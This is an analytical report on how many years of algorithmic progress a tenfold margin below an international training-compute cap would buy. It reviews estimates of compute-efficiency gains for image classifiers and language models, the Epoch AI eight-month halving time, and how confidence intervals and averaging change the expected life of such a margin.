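# How many years of algorithmic progress a tenfold margin in training compute buys

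## From a rate of progress to years of margin

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. The usual unit is the FLOP, one operation on numbers with a decimal point. Manufacturers state a chip's speed in FLOP per second. An NVIDIA A100, a chip built for AI work, runs at up to 312 trillion FLOP per second, so in a week it can perform about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP (Heim and Koessler, *Training Compute Thresholds*, 2024). At that speed, a training run of 10^24 FLOP would take about 5,300 of these chips a week, or one chip about a century. The largest training runs have probably passed 10^26 FLOP, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

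Several proposed international agreements would forbid training runs that use more than a fixed amount of compute. The limits compared in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. They are meant to keep anyone from training a dangerous model, and the drafters would presumably rather limit danger directly, but compute is what they can measure. With a given set of methods, training with less compute produces a weaker model, and the relationship is regular enough that researchers call it a scaling law. A developer can also calculate the compute before training starts, whereas nobody can test a model's abilities until the model exists.

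Outsiders can also check the total without reading any code. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes one way to do this. A data centre keeps a register of what its chips have done, inspectors verify the entries, and the operator then shows that the remaining chip-hours are too few to hide a forbidden run. The hardware makes checking easier. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), whose draft sets its limit at 10^24 FLOP, points out that AI chips are expensive and specialised, and that frontier training needs thousands of them.

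Compute is still a crude proxy for risk. It correlates with a model's prediction error, which correlates with the model's capabilities, which correlate with risk, and Heim and Koessler consider each of these correlations imperfect. They recommend compute thresholds only as a first filter, to identify models that deserve closer study. An outright ban above a fixed amount of compute relies on that proxy far more heavily.

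### Why a fixed cap weakens

The proxy also shifts over time, because researchers keep finding ways to reach the same result with fewer operations, through better model designs, training procedures and data. Together, these improvements are called algorithmic progress. Article III of the draft treaty in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) recognises that dangerous systems will need less compute over time, and requires the parties to review the threshold at least once a year.

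*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes two consequences of algorithmic progress. On monitored machines, a training run below the threshold eventually suffices to produce a dangerous model, so the threshold has to come down. The run needed to produce such a model also fits on smaller and smaller clusters, including clusters too small for anyone to monitor.

The obvious precaution is to set the cap low from the start. If people think danger begins at 10^25 FLOP with current methods, a cap at 10^24 leaves a tenfold margin. Heim and Koessler suggest a buffer of about that size against one source of future gains, the techniques developers apply after the main training run. How long the margin lasts depends on how fast better methods lower the amount of compute at which danger begins.

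*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes the function that turns money into operations, which improves when hardware gets cheaper, from the function that turns operations into performance, which improves with better methods. A margin in FLOP depends only on the second function, so cheaper chips do not move the danger point.

Training costs fall because chips get cheaper as well as because algorithms improve. Training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a fall of about two hundredfold. Over the decade to 2022, the compute needed for that accuracy halved every nine months, or fell about fortyfold every four years. Chip price performance that doubles every two years contributes another fourfold, for a combined reduction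 of about 160-fold, close to the observed fall in cost. Treating the whole fall in cost as algorithmic progress would imply that a tenfold compute margin lasts 1.7 years, whereas the compute figures give 2.5.

Cheaper chips let more actors afford to cheat. Heim and Koessler put the hardware cost of a 10^25 FLOP run at roughly $7 million, so a 10^24 FLOP run would cost about $700,000. If price performance keeps doubling every 2.1 years, as they report for machine-learning chips, the 10^24 run would cost about $70,000 seven years later. A growing stock of chips also makes a secret run quicker, wherever the cap is set. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between two rival powers in which installed compute keeps doubling every six months. The time the trailing country would need to catch the halted leader falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 5.7 months two years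 in. The model's inputs are illustrative assumptions, but the direction of the result doesn't depend much on them.

### Scaling curves and what better methods do to them

A scaling curve plots performance against training compute for models of different sizes trained with the same methods. Researchers put compute on a logarithmic axis, so each equal step to the right multiplies it by the same factor. An essay in the Gradient Updates newsletter of Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, draws the curve as a rising straight line and then shows the effect of an innovation. If the innovation helps equally at every size, the whole line shifts to the left, and every level of performance takes less compute to reach.

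Suppose the old methods needed 8 × 10^24 FLOP to reach a certain score and the new ones need 2 × 10^24. The new methods are four times as efficient, so spending 2 × 10^24 FLOP with them is equivalent to spending 8 × 10^24 with the old ones. Effective compute is actual training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained since a base year. If actual compute stays constant, effective compute doubles in one halving time, the time in which the compute needed for a fixed performance falls by half. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the growth of actual compute for the largest models at about fivefold a year. If methods also became three times as efficient each year, effective compute would grow about fifteenfold a year without a cap, and threefold a year if a cap held actual compute constant.

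All of this assumes a fixed performance, meaning that the old and new models reach the same score on the same test, such as the 93 per cent on ImageNet. Pilz and colleagues distinguish performance in this sense from capabilities, such as being able to solve a coding problem, which are harder to quantify and may appear abruptly. Treaty drafters worry about capabilities, but the measurements hold performance fixed. Heim and Koessler advise regulators against using effective compute for now, because it always depends on the chosen test and there is no agreement on which test to choose.

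The same shifting curve can give two different rates of progress. Catch-up progress is how fast the compute needed to match an existing model's performance falls. If the first model to score 70 per cent on an exam took 10^25 FLOP, and two years later another developer gets 70 per cent with 10^24, catch-up progress was tenfold in two years. Frontier progress is the gain in the largest runs' performance that comes from better methods, at a given amount of compute. If the largest run is 10^26 FLOP both this year and next, and next year's model performs at a level that would have taken 3 × 10^26 with this year's methods, frontier progress is threefold over the year. Pilz and colleagues describe a similar pair as an access effect and a performance effect, though they measure the input in dollars.

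Distillation, the training of a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, speeds up catch-up but not progress at the frontier. The Epoch AI essay cites DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of the abilities of the language model BERT for 3 per cent of the compute that BERT had taken. That is a catch-up gain of more than thirtyfold, but it did not advance the frontier, because BERT had to exist first. A developer whose largest model took 10^25 FLOP cannot distil a better one out of it for another 10^25. So if the danger level lies above every model yet trained, a catch-up rate that includes distillation will understate how long a margin lasts. That rate is the right one if someone trained a dangerous model before the cap came in, or trains one in secret, because others could then distil it.

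### The conversion

Let D be the compute at which danger begins today, and let the cap sit M orders of magnitude below it, at D / 10^M. If better methods cut the requirement by a factor r every year, then after t years it stands at D / r^t. The margin is gone when the requirement meets the cap, which happens when r^t = 10^M. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

t = M / log10(r).

Many studies report a halving time instead. With a halving time of h years, r equals 2^(1/h), and the formula becomes

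t = 3.32 × M × h,

where 3.32 is the number of halvings in a tenfold fall. For a tenfold margin M is 1, and t is then the years per tenfold.

| Rate of algorithmic progress | Gain per year | Halving time | Years per tenfold | Years for a hundredfold margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halving every 16 months | 1.7× | 16 months | 4.4 | 8.9 |
| Halving every 8 months | 2.8× | 8 months | 2.2 | 4.4 |
| 3 times a year | 3× | 7.6 months | 2.1 | 4.2 |
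| 10 times a year | 10× | 3.6 months | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 60 times a year | 60× | 2.0 months | 0.56 | 1.1 |

If the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months, which is close to the best-known estimate for language models, efficiency improves nearly threefold a year. The top of the range looks more dramatic as a rate than in years. Going from 3 to 10 times a year shortens a tenfold margin by 1.1 years, and going from 10 to 60 shortens it by less than six months more.

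Each further tenfold increase in the margin adds the same number of years but requires a cap ten times lower. If algorithmic progress is threefold a year, a cap meant to last ten years would have to start 3^10, or about 59,000, times below the danger point. The alternative is to keep lowering the cap, for example at Miotti's yearly review. At the table's threefold rate, the parties would have to cut the cap to a third of its previous level at every meeting to keep the margin constant. At tenfold a year, a tenfold margin would be used up between one meeting and the next, and at sixtyfold it would be gone before the first meeting.

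### Intervals and averages

Published rates come with wide confidence intervals, and the only safe way to convert a rate is to convert each end of its interval separately. This is easy with halving times, because the time a tenfold gain takes is proportional to the halving time. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, an economic model of whether AI research could come to accelerate itself, collects two estimates of the halving time. The estimate for image classification is 9 months, with a 95 per cent interval of 4 to 25 months, and the estimate for language models is 8.4 months, with an interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. At these rates, a tenfold gain takes 2.5 years (1.1 to 6.9) for image classification and 2.3 years (1.2 to 4.0) for language models.

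Rates per year are harder to convert into years of margin. The best guess in the Epoch AI essay is 10 times a year, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 50. Because faster progress gives a shorter duration, the result is 1.0 year with an interval of 0.59 to 3.3. The fast end of the rate interval is further from the best guess, at 40 above it against 8 below for the slow end, but after conversion to years the slow end is further away. Moving from the best guess to 50 takes five months off the margin, while moving to 2 adds more than two years. The slow end therefore matters more to the margin, though a reader who sees "2 to 50 times a year" may worry mostly about the 50.

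Averaging rates of progress before converting them to years gives the wrong expected margin for the same reason. Barnett cites estimates from 3x to 60x a year. If, for illustration, the true rate is equally likely to be 3x or 60x, a tenfold margin lasts either 2.10 or 0.56 years, and its expected duration is 1.33 years. Averaging the rates first gives 31.5x a year, which is neither of the possible rates, and a margin of 0.67 years, half the expected duration.

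The 1.33-year figure also needs care. By then, a dangerous model would need about 23 times less compute than the cap allows if progress is fast, but still 2.3 times the cap if progress is slow. Anyone mainly concerned about the cap failing unnoticed should plan on 0.56 years and not count on having longer.

Some researchers average the logarithms of the yearly gains, which reduces the influence of the largest rates. Tadepalli does this with four estimates, giving half the weight to one based on the price of running models and a sixth to each of three based on training compute. The pooled rate is about 2.5-fold a year, which would use up a tenfold margin in 2.5 years. Converting the four estimates to years before averaging, with the same weights, gives about six years. Nearly all of the difference comes from a single slow estimate, which implies about 26 years for a tenfold gain. Pooling growth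 rates suits Tadepalli's model, which takes the growth rate as an input, but calculating the expected life of a margin requires averaging the years.

### The constant rate

Both formulas assume that r is constant, so that the requirement falls by the same factor every year for as long as the margin lasts, at whatever scale the cap is set. Every conversion of a measured rate into years depends on this assumption, and there are reasons to doubt each part of it.

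The Epoch AI essay acknowledges that it models progress as exponential growth that depends only on the date. This implies that all laboratories have equally good methods at any given time, which is false. A cap based on average methods will fail earlier against the best ones.

The rate of algorithmic progress may also depend on scale. Researchers usually attribute to algorithms whatever improvement the growth of compute does not explain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) calls the standard form of this model misspecified because past gains have come mostly at large scales. The scaling curve has become steeper as well as shifting left, so the gain is larger at 10^26 FLOP than at 10^24. A cap holds training at the smaller scale, where a rate measured on ever larger runs would overstate progress, so the margin would last longer than the formula predicts.

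However, *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) tested whether the benefit of extra compute changed between periods, using scores on the knowledge test MMLU-Pro, and found no statistically significant change. But all the estimated changes were positive, and the one for late 2023 to mid-2024 would make the slope about a fifth steeper, so the result is consistent with either a constant slope or a modestly rising one.

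The rate of progress may change. The agreement that Scher and colleagues propose would restrict research into better algorithms as well as large training runs, which should slow progress if it works. AI systems that do AI research could speed it up. The same formula covers both cases, since the margin ends when the yearly logarithms of r add up to M. If progress is threefold in the first year and tenfold a year from then on, a tenfold margin lasts 1.5 years, compared with 2.1 at a constant threefold rate. If research restrictions halve the logarithmic rate after a threefold first year, it lasts 3.2 years. The margin also starts to shrink on the day the drafters choose the number, well before the agreement takes effect. After a year of negotiation at threefold progress, a tenfold margin is down to 3.3, which lasts another thirteen months at the same rate.

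## Image classifiers and the first estimates

Researchers first measured algorithmic progress in machine learning on image classifiers, programs that assign labels to pictures. They now measure it mainly on language models, and nobody proposes compute caps to stop image classifiers. The image studies still matter because many later estimates use one of their two methods, and because early forecasts of when powerful AI would arrive took their rates of algorithmic progress from these studies.

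### Counting operations to a fixed accuracy

In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) measured how far the training compute needed to match AlexNet fell between 2012 and 2019. AlexNet is the 2012 network that set off the current wave of interest in neural networks. Their copy of it had the correct label among its five best guesses for 79.1 per cent of ImageNet's test pictures, and they required every other network to reach that accuracy.

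The two OpenAI researchers mostly trained public re-implementations of well-known networks with the suggested settings. For each network, they multiplied the operations per picture by the number of pictures in the training set and the number of passes through the set needed to reach the target. AlexNet took 90 passes over 1.28 million pictures, at 0.77 billion operations per picture. EfficientNet-b0, published in 2019, took 4 passes at 0.39 billion operations per picture. The number of passes fell about 22-fold and the operations per picture halved, so the total fell 44-fold.

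A 44-fold fall over seven years is equivalent to a tenfold fall every 4.3 years. The headline figure is a doubling of efficiency every 16 months, or a tenfold gain every 4.4 years. It comes from a trend line that also includes the intermediate models.

Only six of the 16 networks Hernandez and Brown measured set that trend. They were AlexNet and the five that reached its accuracy of 79.1 per cent with less compute than any network before them. GoogLeNet, in 2014, used 4.3 times less compute than AlexNet, MobileNet 11 times less, two versions of ShuffleNet 21 and 25 times less, and EfficientNet 44 times less. Some more famous networks did badly. ResNet-50, whose final accuracy is about 93 per cent, needed only 2.2 times less compute than AlexNet to reach 79.1 per cent, and VGG-11 needed 38 per cent more. A low target favours small networks such as MobileNet and ShuffleNet, which were designed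 for phones. When Hernandez and Brown shrank ResNet-50 to a more suitable size, it reached the target with about half the compute.

The result also depends on details of the training procedure. AlexNet had reached 78.8 per cent after 62 of its 90 passes, and if its designers had stopped there, the measured seven-year gain would have been 30-fold (4.7 years per tenfold) instead of 44-fold. The learning rate, which sets how strongly a network adjusts after each batch of pictures, mattered even more. Under the standard schedule, many newer networks reached the target accuracy at exactly the 31st pass, just after the learning rate dropped tenfold. Hernandez and Brown smoothed the schedule for every network except AlexNet, which often raised the measured efficiency two to four times without meaningfully changing the final accuracy.

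### Faster gains on other tasks

Hernandez and Brown also made rougher comparisons at a higher ImageNet accuracy and on three other tasks. The last column converts their halving times.

| Task | Models compared | Saving | Period | Halving time | Years per tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, AlexNet's accuracy | AlexNet, EfficientNet | 44× | 7 years | 16 months | 4.4 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50's accuracy | ResNet-50, EfficientNet | 10× | 4 years | 17 months | 4.7 |
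| English–French translation | Seq2Seq, Transformer | 61× | 3 years | 6 months | 1.7 |
| English–French translation | GNMT, Transformer | 9× | 1 year | 4 months | 1.1 |
| Go | AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero | 8× | 1 year | 4 months | 1.1 |
| Dota 2, a video game | OpenAI Five, its rerun | 5× | 2 months | 25 days | 0.2 |

The ResNet-50 row lists 4.7 years per tenfold saving, but a tenfold saving in four years is 4.0 years per tenfold. Both figures are close to the AlexNet result.

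The two game results deserve little weight because each comes mostly from one research group over a short period. OpenAI Five also trained for ten months while the game's makers changed its balance about every two weeks. The rerun trained only on the final version, so some of the fivefold saving came from not having to adapt to those changes. The translation results deserve more weight, but both comparisons end with the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. A period that ends with such a major invention probably overstates the usual pace of progress.

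The 44-fold figure may also be too low, because the count starts with AlexNet and so leaves out whatever AlexNet itself contributed. Hernandez and Brown suspect that the first system to reach a new capability often saves more compute than all the refinements that follow. They guess that scaling up DQN, an earlier game-playing program, to AlphaGo's level at Go could easily have taken a thousand times more compute. OpenAI's *AI and efficiency*, a summary of the research, similarly describes AI development as a first version that needs a lot of compute, followed by versions that need much less.

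The drafters of a compute cap want to prevent a capability that no model has yet shown. If the compute needed for a capability falls fastest before anyone achieves it, a tenfold margin would last less than 4.4 years. But the argument for this faster fall rests on thought experiments, since the comparison runs would be far too expensive to carry out.

### A curve fitted to 124 classifiers

Two years later Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, tried a different method. They took 124 ImageNet classifiers as first published, each with its accuracy, date, training data and estimated compute, and fitted a model that predicts accuracy from the other three. Accuracy in this model rises along an S-shaped curve with the quantity

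C = constant + 0.159 × (year − 2012) + 0.154 × ln(compute),

and a second S-shaped curve does the same for data.

The two coefficients give the rate of algorithmic progress. Each year adds 0.159 to C, the same as increasing ln(compute) by 0.159/0.154, or 1.03. Since e^1.03 is about 2.8, a year of better methods has the same effect as 2.8 times the compute, so the compute needed for a given performance halves about every eight months. Erdil and Besiroglu then refitted the model to 100 resampled versions of the dataset. The halving time averaged 8.95 months, with a 95 per cent interval of 3.55 to 25.4, which they round to nine months and 4 to 25. The earlier figure of 2.5 years per tenfold (1.1 to 6.9) for image classification comes from this estimate.

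The interval is wide because quite different sets of coefficients fit the data almost equally well, and more than half of the classifiers were trained on the same set of about a million pictures. Erdil and Besiroglu assumed a constant rate of progress because they had too few early models to estimate anything more complicated. They warn readers not to conclude that progress was constant, so their study is not evidence for the constant-rate assumption behind the conversion into years.

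### Why one benchmark gave 16 months and nine

Sixteen months is well inside the interval of 4 to 25 months, so the two studies don't contradict each other. Their central estimates still differ by a factor of almost two, and Erdil and Besiroglu offer two explanations.

AlexNet's accuracy is an easy target. An old network can reach a low accuracy with somewhat more compute, so better methods appear to save little. It may need vastly more compute to reach a high accuracy, which makes the saving look enormous. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated the halving time at five levels of top-1 accuracy, which counts only a network's first guess. The halving time falls from 7.7 months at 60 per cent accuracy to 6.7 at 80 per cent, 5.4 at 84 per cent and 0.67 at 88 per cent. At these rates, a tenfold reduction in compute takes 2.1 years at 60 per cent accuracy and about ten weeks at 88 per cent.

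But AlexNet scores about 63 per cent on this measure, so even near AlexNet's level their estimate is about half of 16 months. Hernandez and Brown found nearly the same halving time at ResNet-50's much higher accuracy as at AlexNet's. The accuracy level matters a lot only close to the best results of the day. The estimate of ten weeks per tenfold is too unreliable for planning there, because it depends on how an old network's curve flattens out at amounts of compute never used to train it.

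Their other explanation is that the 2020 study ran its copies of old networks on modern software, which would make the old networks look too good and the gain too small. Erdil and Besiroglu left re-implementations out of their own data for this reason. The argument works for some improvements. For example, Hernandez and Brown believe that their copy of AlexNet started from better initial values than the original. Faster software libraries, which Erdil and Besiroglu emphasise, are a weaker case, because they shorten the training time without changing the number of operations, and so don't use up a margin in FLOP. If anything, they could distort the 2022 study, which inferred the compute of some models from chip time at an assumed rate of use, so that a chip that wasted less time would look like a better algorithm.

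The rest of the gap probably comes from how each study measures progress. Hernandez and Brown follow a handful of record-setting networks to a single target, AlexNet's accuracy. Designers usually tune a network for its final accuracy, which for the newer networks was not AlexNet's, so they could probably have reached the target with less compute than they did. Erdil and Besiroglu fit one curve to many accuracy levels, using both record-setting and ordinary models. Their term for the year includes any steady improvement that compute and data don't explain, even from tricks that work only on ImageNet. Hernandez and Brown's method therefore tends to understate the speed of progress, while Erdil and Besiroglu's may overstate it. The shorter figure, 2.5 years, is safer for choosing a margin.

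### The vision rates in forecasts

The best-known forecast to use these figures is Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report *Biological Anchors*, which estimated when developers could afford the compute to train an AI that transforms the economy. Astral Codex Ten's 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, quotes her passage on algorithmic progress. She relied mainly on Hernandez and Brown but assumed slower progress than they had measured. She reasoned that researchers could optimise directly for ImageNet, but would have to rely on proxies to make progress towards a transformative model because nobody had trained one yet. She also wrote that she had done very little research on this part of the forecast.

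Her final estimate was progress of about 30 per cent a year, at which a tenfold gain takes 8.8 years. The retrospective compares this with a later estimate of 200 per cent a year, or a threefold annual gain, at which a tenfold gain takes 2.1 years. A treaty drafter relying on the 2020 forecast would have expected a tenfold margin to last about four times as long as the later estimate implies.

Astral Codex Ten attributes the error in Cotra's estimate to the choice of AlexNet, an easy task on which progress looks slow, and points out that measured rates vary by an order of magnitude with difficulty. In Erdil and Besiroglu's figures, though, nearly all of that variation comes from the 88 per cent level. Cotra's adjustment also accounts for part of the error. Without that adjustment, the 16-month halving time would have given 4.4 years, still about twice the later figure.

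In 2023 Epoch AI released a forecasting model that started from the faster vision rate, 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, with an 80 per cent interval of 0.244 to 0.775. Epoch then multiplied this rate by a factor, taken from a poll of its staff, to account for the difference between vision models and potentially transformative ones. The median factor is about two thirds, which raises the central estimate from 2.5 years per tenfold margin in compute to 3.8.

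The result also came up in the debate about pausing AI development. In the comments on *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, an online summary of the 2022 study, one reader argued that a permanent ban on training runs above the current size would at most double the time to advanced AI, because researchers find better methods through many small experiments. Another objected that the study can't be used to predict what would happen if compute stopped growing. The experiments behind better methods also need compute, and the classifiers in the dataset all date from years when compute was growing quickly. This is a good objection to any rate estimated from such a period. How much it matters depends on whether a cap would still let researchers run many small experiments.

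### From pictures to language

Hernandez and Brown attributed most of the 44-fold gain to techniques not specific to images, such as sparser connections between units and shortcuts that let a signal skip layers. They expected similar rates of improvement on other tasks that attracted heavy investment and showed clear progress, but were unsure about reasoning tasks.

A co-author of the 2022 study was more cautious in his replies to readers of the online summary. He argued that some progress on ImageNet is overfitting to the benchmark, and cited experiments in which a training method that lowered ImageNet accuracy produced networks that adapted better to other pictures. ImageNet researchers also see immediately whether an idea works, while people trying to build general AI get feedback much more slowly. He guessed that progress towards general AI would be slower than in vision, and advised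 against forecasting timelines from a point estimate of about one doubling a year.

Progress was no slower on the language benchmarks that researchers measured next. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* estimates a halving time of about eight months, close to the vision figure. Erdil and Besiroglu worked on both studies, and both fit a statistical model to published results, which limits how far the agreement supports either estimate. Comparing the two would not reveal an error they share. The caution about general AI could still be right, since a language benchmark is also a fixed target that researchers can optimise for.

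The difference in scale is another reason the rate may not carry over. AlexNet's training took about 5 × 10^17 FLOP, about two million times less than a cap of 10^24 FLOP would allow. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) find in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that some innovations improve language models' efficiency more in larger training runs. If the same is true of image classifiers, a rate measured at AlexNet's accuracy would understate progress in runs near the cap, and 4.4 years per tenfold efficiency gain would be too long for those runs as well.

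## Language-model pre-training and the eight-month halving time

The best-known rate for language models comes from Epoch AI's 2024 study of pre-training, the long first stage of training in which a model learns to predict text. Using models published between 2012 and 2023, the researchers estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a tenfold margin lasts 2.2 years. The central estimate is nearly the same in both versions of the paper, but the first version's headline interval implies 1.4 to 3.9 years and the second's implies 0.6 to 6.1. A critic has since argued that the method's estimates could be much too high or much too low.

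### The models and the test

This study measures performance by how well a model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. A model's loss is high if it gave a low probability to the token that came next. Papers usually report perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 20 means the model's uncertainty is about the same as in a choice between 20 equally likely tokens.

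Epoch AI used three test sets on which researchers had reported results for years: WikiText-103 and WikiText-2, which use the same Wikipedia test articles, and the older Penn Treebank. The team collected over 400 models from about 200 papers and tested 25 models itself. It could use only the 231 models with a known perplexity, publication date, size and amount of training data. The main analysis kept at most three models per paper, which removed about 50 of the 231.

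The researchers left out distilled models, so their rate doesn't include gains from distillation. The remaining models are small by current standards. About 80 per cent of those with known training compute used between 4 × 10^17 and 10^22 FLOP, so a cap of 10^24 FLOP is 100 times the top of that range.

### A scaling law with a term for time

Hernandez and Brown could compare image classifiers at one fixed accuracy because they retrained the networks themselves. Few of the published language models share a perplexity, so Epoch AI fitted a formula to all of them. It started from the scaling law that Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022:

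L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

Here L is the loss, N the number of parameters (the adjustable values in the model) and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data. The other two terms are the errors from having a finite model and finite data. The researchers then let both errors shrink by a fixed proportion every year:

L = (A / N^α) × e^(−at) + (B / D^β) × e^(−bt)

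where t is the number of years since a base year. They dropped E because their data were too noisy to estimate it. Putting it back changed the halving time only slightly, to 8.8 months.

In this formula, a year of better methods has the same effect as multiplying the parameters by e^(a/α) and the data by e^(b/β). Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so effective compute grows by the product of those two factors. The halving time in years is therefore

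h = ln 2 / (a/α + b/β).

The fitted values are 0.004 for a, 0.068 for α, 0.036 for b and 0.040 for β, so a/α is about 0.06 and b/β is 0.90. A year of progress therefore has the same effect as 6 per cent more parameters and 2.5 times as much data, or 2.6 times the compute, and the halving time is 8.7 months. Refitting the formula to 100 resampled versions of the dataset gave a median halving time of 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

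Only the combined effect of a and b is reasonably stable. Their estimated values would imply that nearly all progress came from getting more out of the data, but this split isn't reliable, because neither a nor b on its own differs significantly from zero, and in the resampled fits one tends to be high when the other is low. The fit also can't separate better data from better use of the same data. These distinctions don't affect how long a margin lasts, since any of these gains lowers the compute that a dangerous model needs.

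The small values of α and β are a bigger problem, because the formula divides by them. If β were 0.08 instead of 0.04 and nothing else changed, the halving time would be about 16 months and a tenfold margin would last 4.5 years instead of 2.4.

### Choosing among ninety fits

The formula is one of 15 structures that Epoch AI tried. Some let progress work only through parameters or only through data, some gave each test set its own coefficients, and some let the exponents α and β change over time. The researchers combined each structure with six strengths of regularisation, a penalty that keeps the coefficients small, which gave 90 candidates. To rank them, they fitted each candidate to every language model but one, predicted the loss of the left-out model, and repeated this for each model.

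They chose a structure in which each test set has its own A and B and all three share everything else. Its average squared error was 0.0486, against 0.0485 for the best candidate, which had two more parameters and gave each test set its own rate of progress. A version with no progress over time had an error about 30 per cent larger, so the date helps to predict performance. A version in which better methods only steepen the scaling curve did no better than the one with no progress. The researchers concluded that steepening had been negligible, but they had so few models above 10^22 FLOP that they could hardly have detected steepening at the scale of a cap.

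Since several candidates fitted about equally well, they also pooled the halving times from the best ten. The median was 7.8 months, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months. This is equivalent to 2.2 years of progress per tenfold margin in compute (0.4 to 4.9 years).

How training data is counted affects the result more than the structure does. Early models often went over a small dataset many times, in some papers hundreds of times. The main fit counts each token once. In the later, conference version of the paper, Epoch AI reports a halving time of 6.1 months on that definition and 3.0 months if every pass counts in full. Assuming a single pass wherever a paper doesn't give the number lowers the second figure to 1.7 months, with an interval wide enough to include no progress. The researchers distrust these variants because a model learns less from each repeated pass. If later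 passes count for less, the halving time is 3.4 or 5.8 months, depending on whether the single-pass assumption is made. Across all of these definitions, the central estimate for a tenfold compute margin ranges from 0.5 to 1.7 years of algorithmic progress.

A cruder check gives longer halving times. The researchers picked two reference models and tracked how much compute later models needed to reach a similar perplexity. The halving times were 11.7 and 16.6 months, which would make a tenfold margin last 3.2 and 4.6 years respectively. Each estimate relies on only a few models, and the same check in the paper's first version gave halving times from 5.9 to 14.9 months, so the result is inconclusive. It does suggest that 2.2 years is not obviously too long.

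Changes in how researchers run the tests could also be mistaken for progress. Epoch AI estimates that a year of better methods lowers perplexity by about 10 per cent. Splitting text into parts of words instead of whole words can lower it by about 30 per cent in an otherwise unchanged model, as much as three or four years of progress would. But most models tested on any one of the three sets split the text in similar ways, and a fit that accounted for vocabulary size still gave a halving time of 8.0 months.

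The researchers also tested whether progress had sped up, by fitting one rate before a chosen year and another after it. The later rate was faster for every cut-off from 2016 to 2020, but usually only marginally, with a large difference only for 2017. They had too few models to rule out a moderate acceleration. If progress did accelerate, the average rate over the whole period would be too slow to use for a cap that starts now.

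### The 22,000-fold total

At the estimated rate, the algorithmic gain from 2014 to 2023 is about 22,000-fold, which is 14.4 halvings in nine years, or one every seven and a half months. The compute used in training runs grew about a million-fold over the same period, so Epoch AI credits more of the improvement to compute than to algorithms.

The researchers call the 22,000-fold saving a naive extrapolation. Nobody has observed a saving that large, and they note that no pair of models in their dataset shows a gain of even 10,000-fold. Such a pair could hardly exist, since nobody in 2014 trained a language model with nearly enough compute for the comparison. The figure is also extremely sensitive to the halving time. Over nine years, a halving time of 14 months gives a saving of about 210-fold and one of 5 months gives about three-million-fold, and both halving times are within the first version's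 headline interval.

The extrapolation also assumes that every gain works equally well at every scale. Some older designs are more efficient than the transformer in small training runs, and some tricks help small models but not large ones. Epoch AI therefore warns against concluding that a tiny model built with every modern technique could now match a much larger one. Gundlach and colleagues later ran retraining experiments and surveyed the literature, and could account for less than a hundredfold of the total gain at small scale.

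The study also estimates how much of the total came from the transformer, introduced in 2017. Epoch AI added a factor to the formula that lowers the loss only for transformers. In a dataset of 103 transformers and 127 other models, the reduction was 4.6 per cent. Loss falls so slowly with compute that an older design would need 7.2 times the compute to make up the difference, with a 95 per cent interval of 3.3 to 45.7. This ratio is called the transformer's compute-equivalent gain. A 7.2-fold gain accounts for about a fifth of the halvings in the 22,000-fold total, or almost two years of average progress. The conference version raises the gain to 9.6-fold, which is about two years.

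For a cap, the timing of such a gain matters as much as its size. A 7.2-fold gain reduces a tenfold margin to 1.4-fold, and a 9.6-fold gain removes almost all of it. The fitted trend spreads this loss over two years, but the margin would shrink as fast as developers adopted the new design, so a yearly review of the threshold could easily come too late.

### Why the interval widened

The first version of the paper, posted in March 2024, gives a headline 95 per cent confidence interval of 5 to 14 months for the halving time, or 1.4 to 3.9 years of progress per tenfold margin in compute. The version at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, keeps the eight-month estimate in its abstract, but Epoch AI now gives a 90 per cent interval of 2 to 22 months, or 0.6 to 6.1 years. The newer interval is more than twice as wide, although a lower confidence level should make it narrower.

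Much of the difference arises because the abstract now reports a different interval. The range of 5 to 14 months comes from the preferred fit alone, while the range of 2 to 22 months matches the pooled estimate. The table compares estimates of the same kind, with 95 per cent intervals in brackets.

| Estimate | Halving time in months | Years per tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| First version, preferred fit | 8.4 (4.5 to 14.3) | 2.3 (1.2 to 4.0) |
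| First version, ten best fits pooled | 7.8 (1.5 to 17.6) | 2.2 (0.4 to 4.9) |
| NeurIPS version, preferred fit | 6.1 (2.4 to 14.8) | 1.7 (0.7 to 4.1) |
| NeurIPS version, structures pooled | 7.5 (0.9 to 24.6) | 2.1 (0.2 to 6.8) |

In an appendix, Epoch AI gives two reasons for the remaining changes. The researchers rechecked the data and corrected errors, which moved the results by less than the uncertainty they had already reported. They also changed the pooling, because the ten best candidates could include the same structure several times with different penalties. The new version uses each structure once, with its best penalty, which gives more weight to the disagreement between structures.

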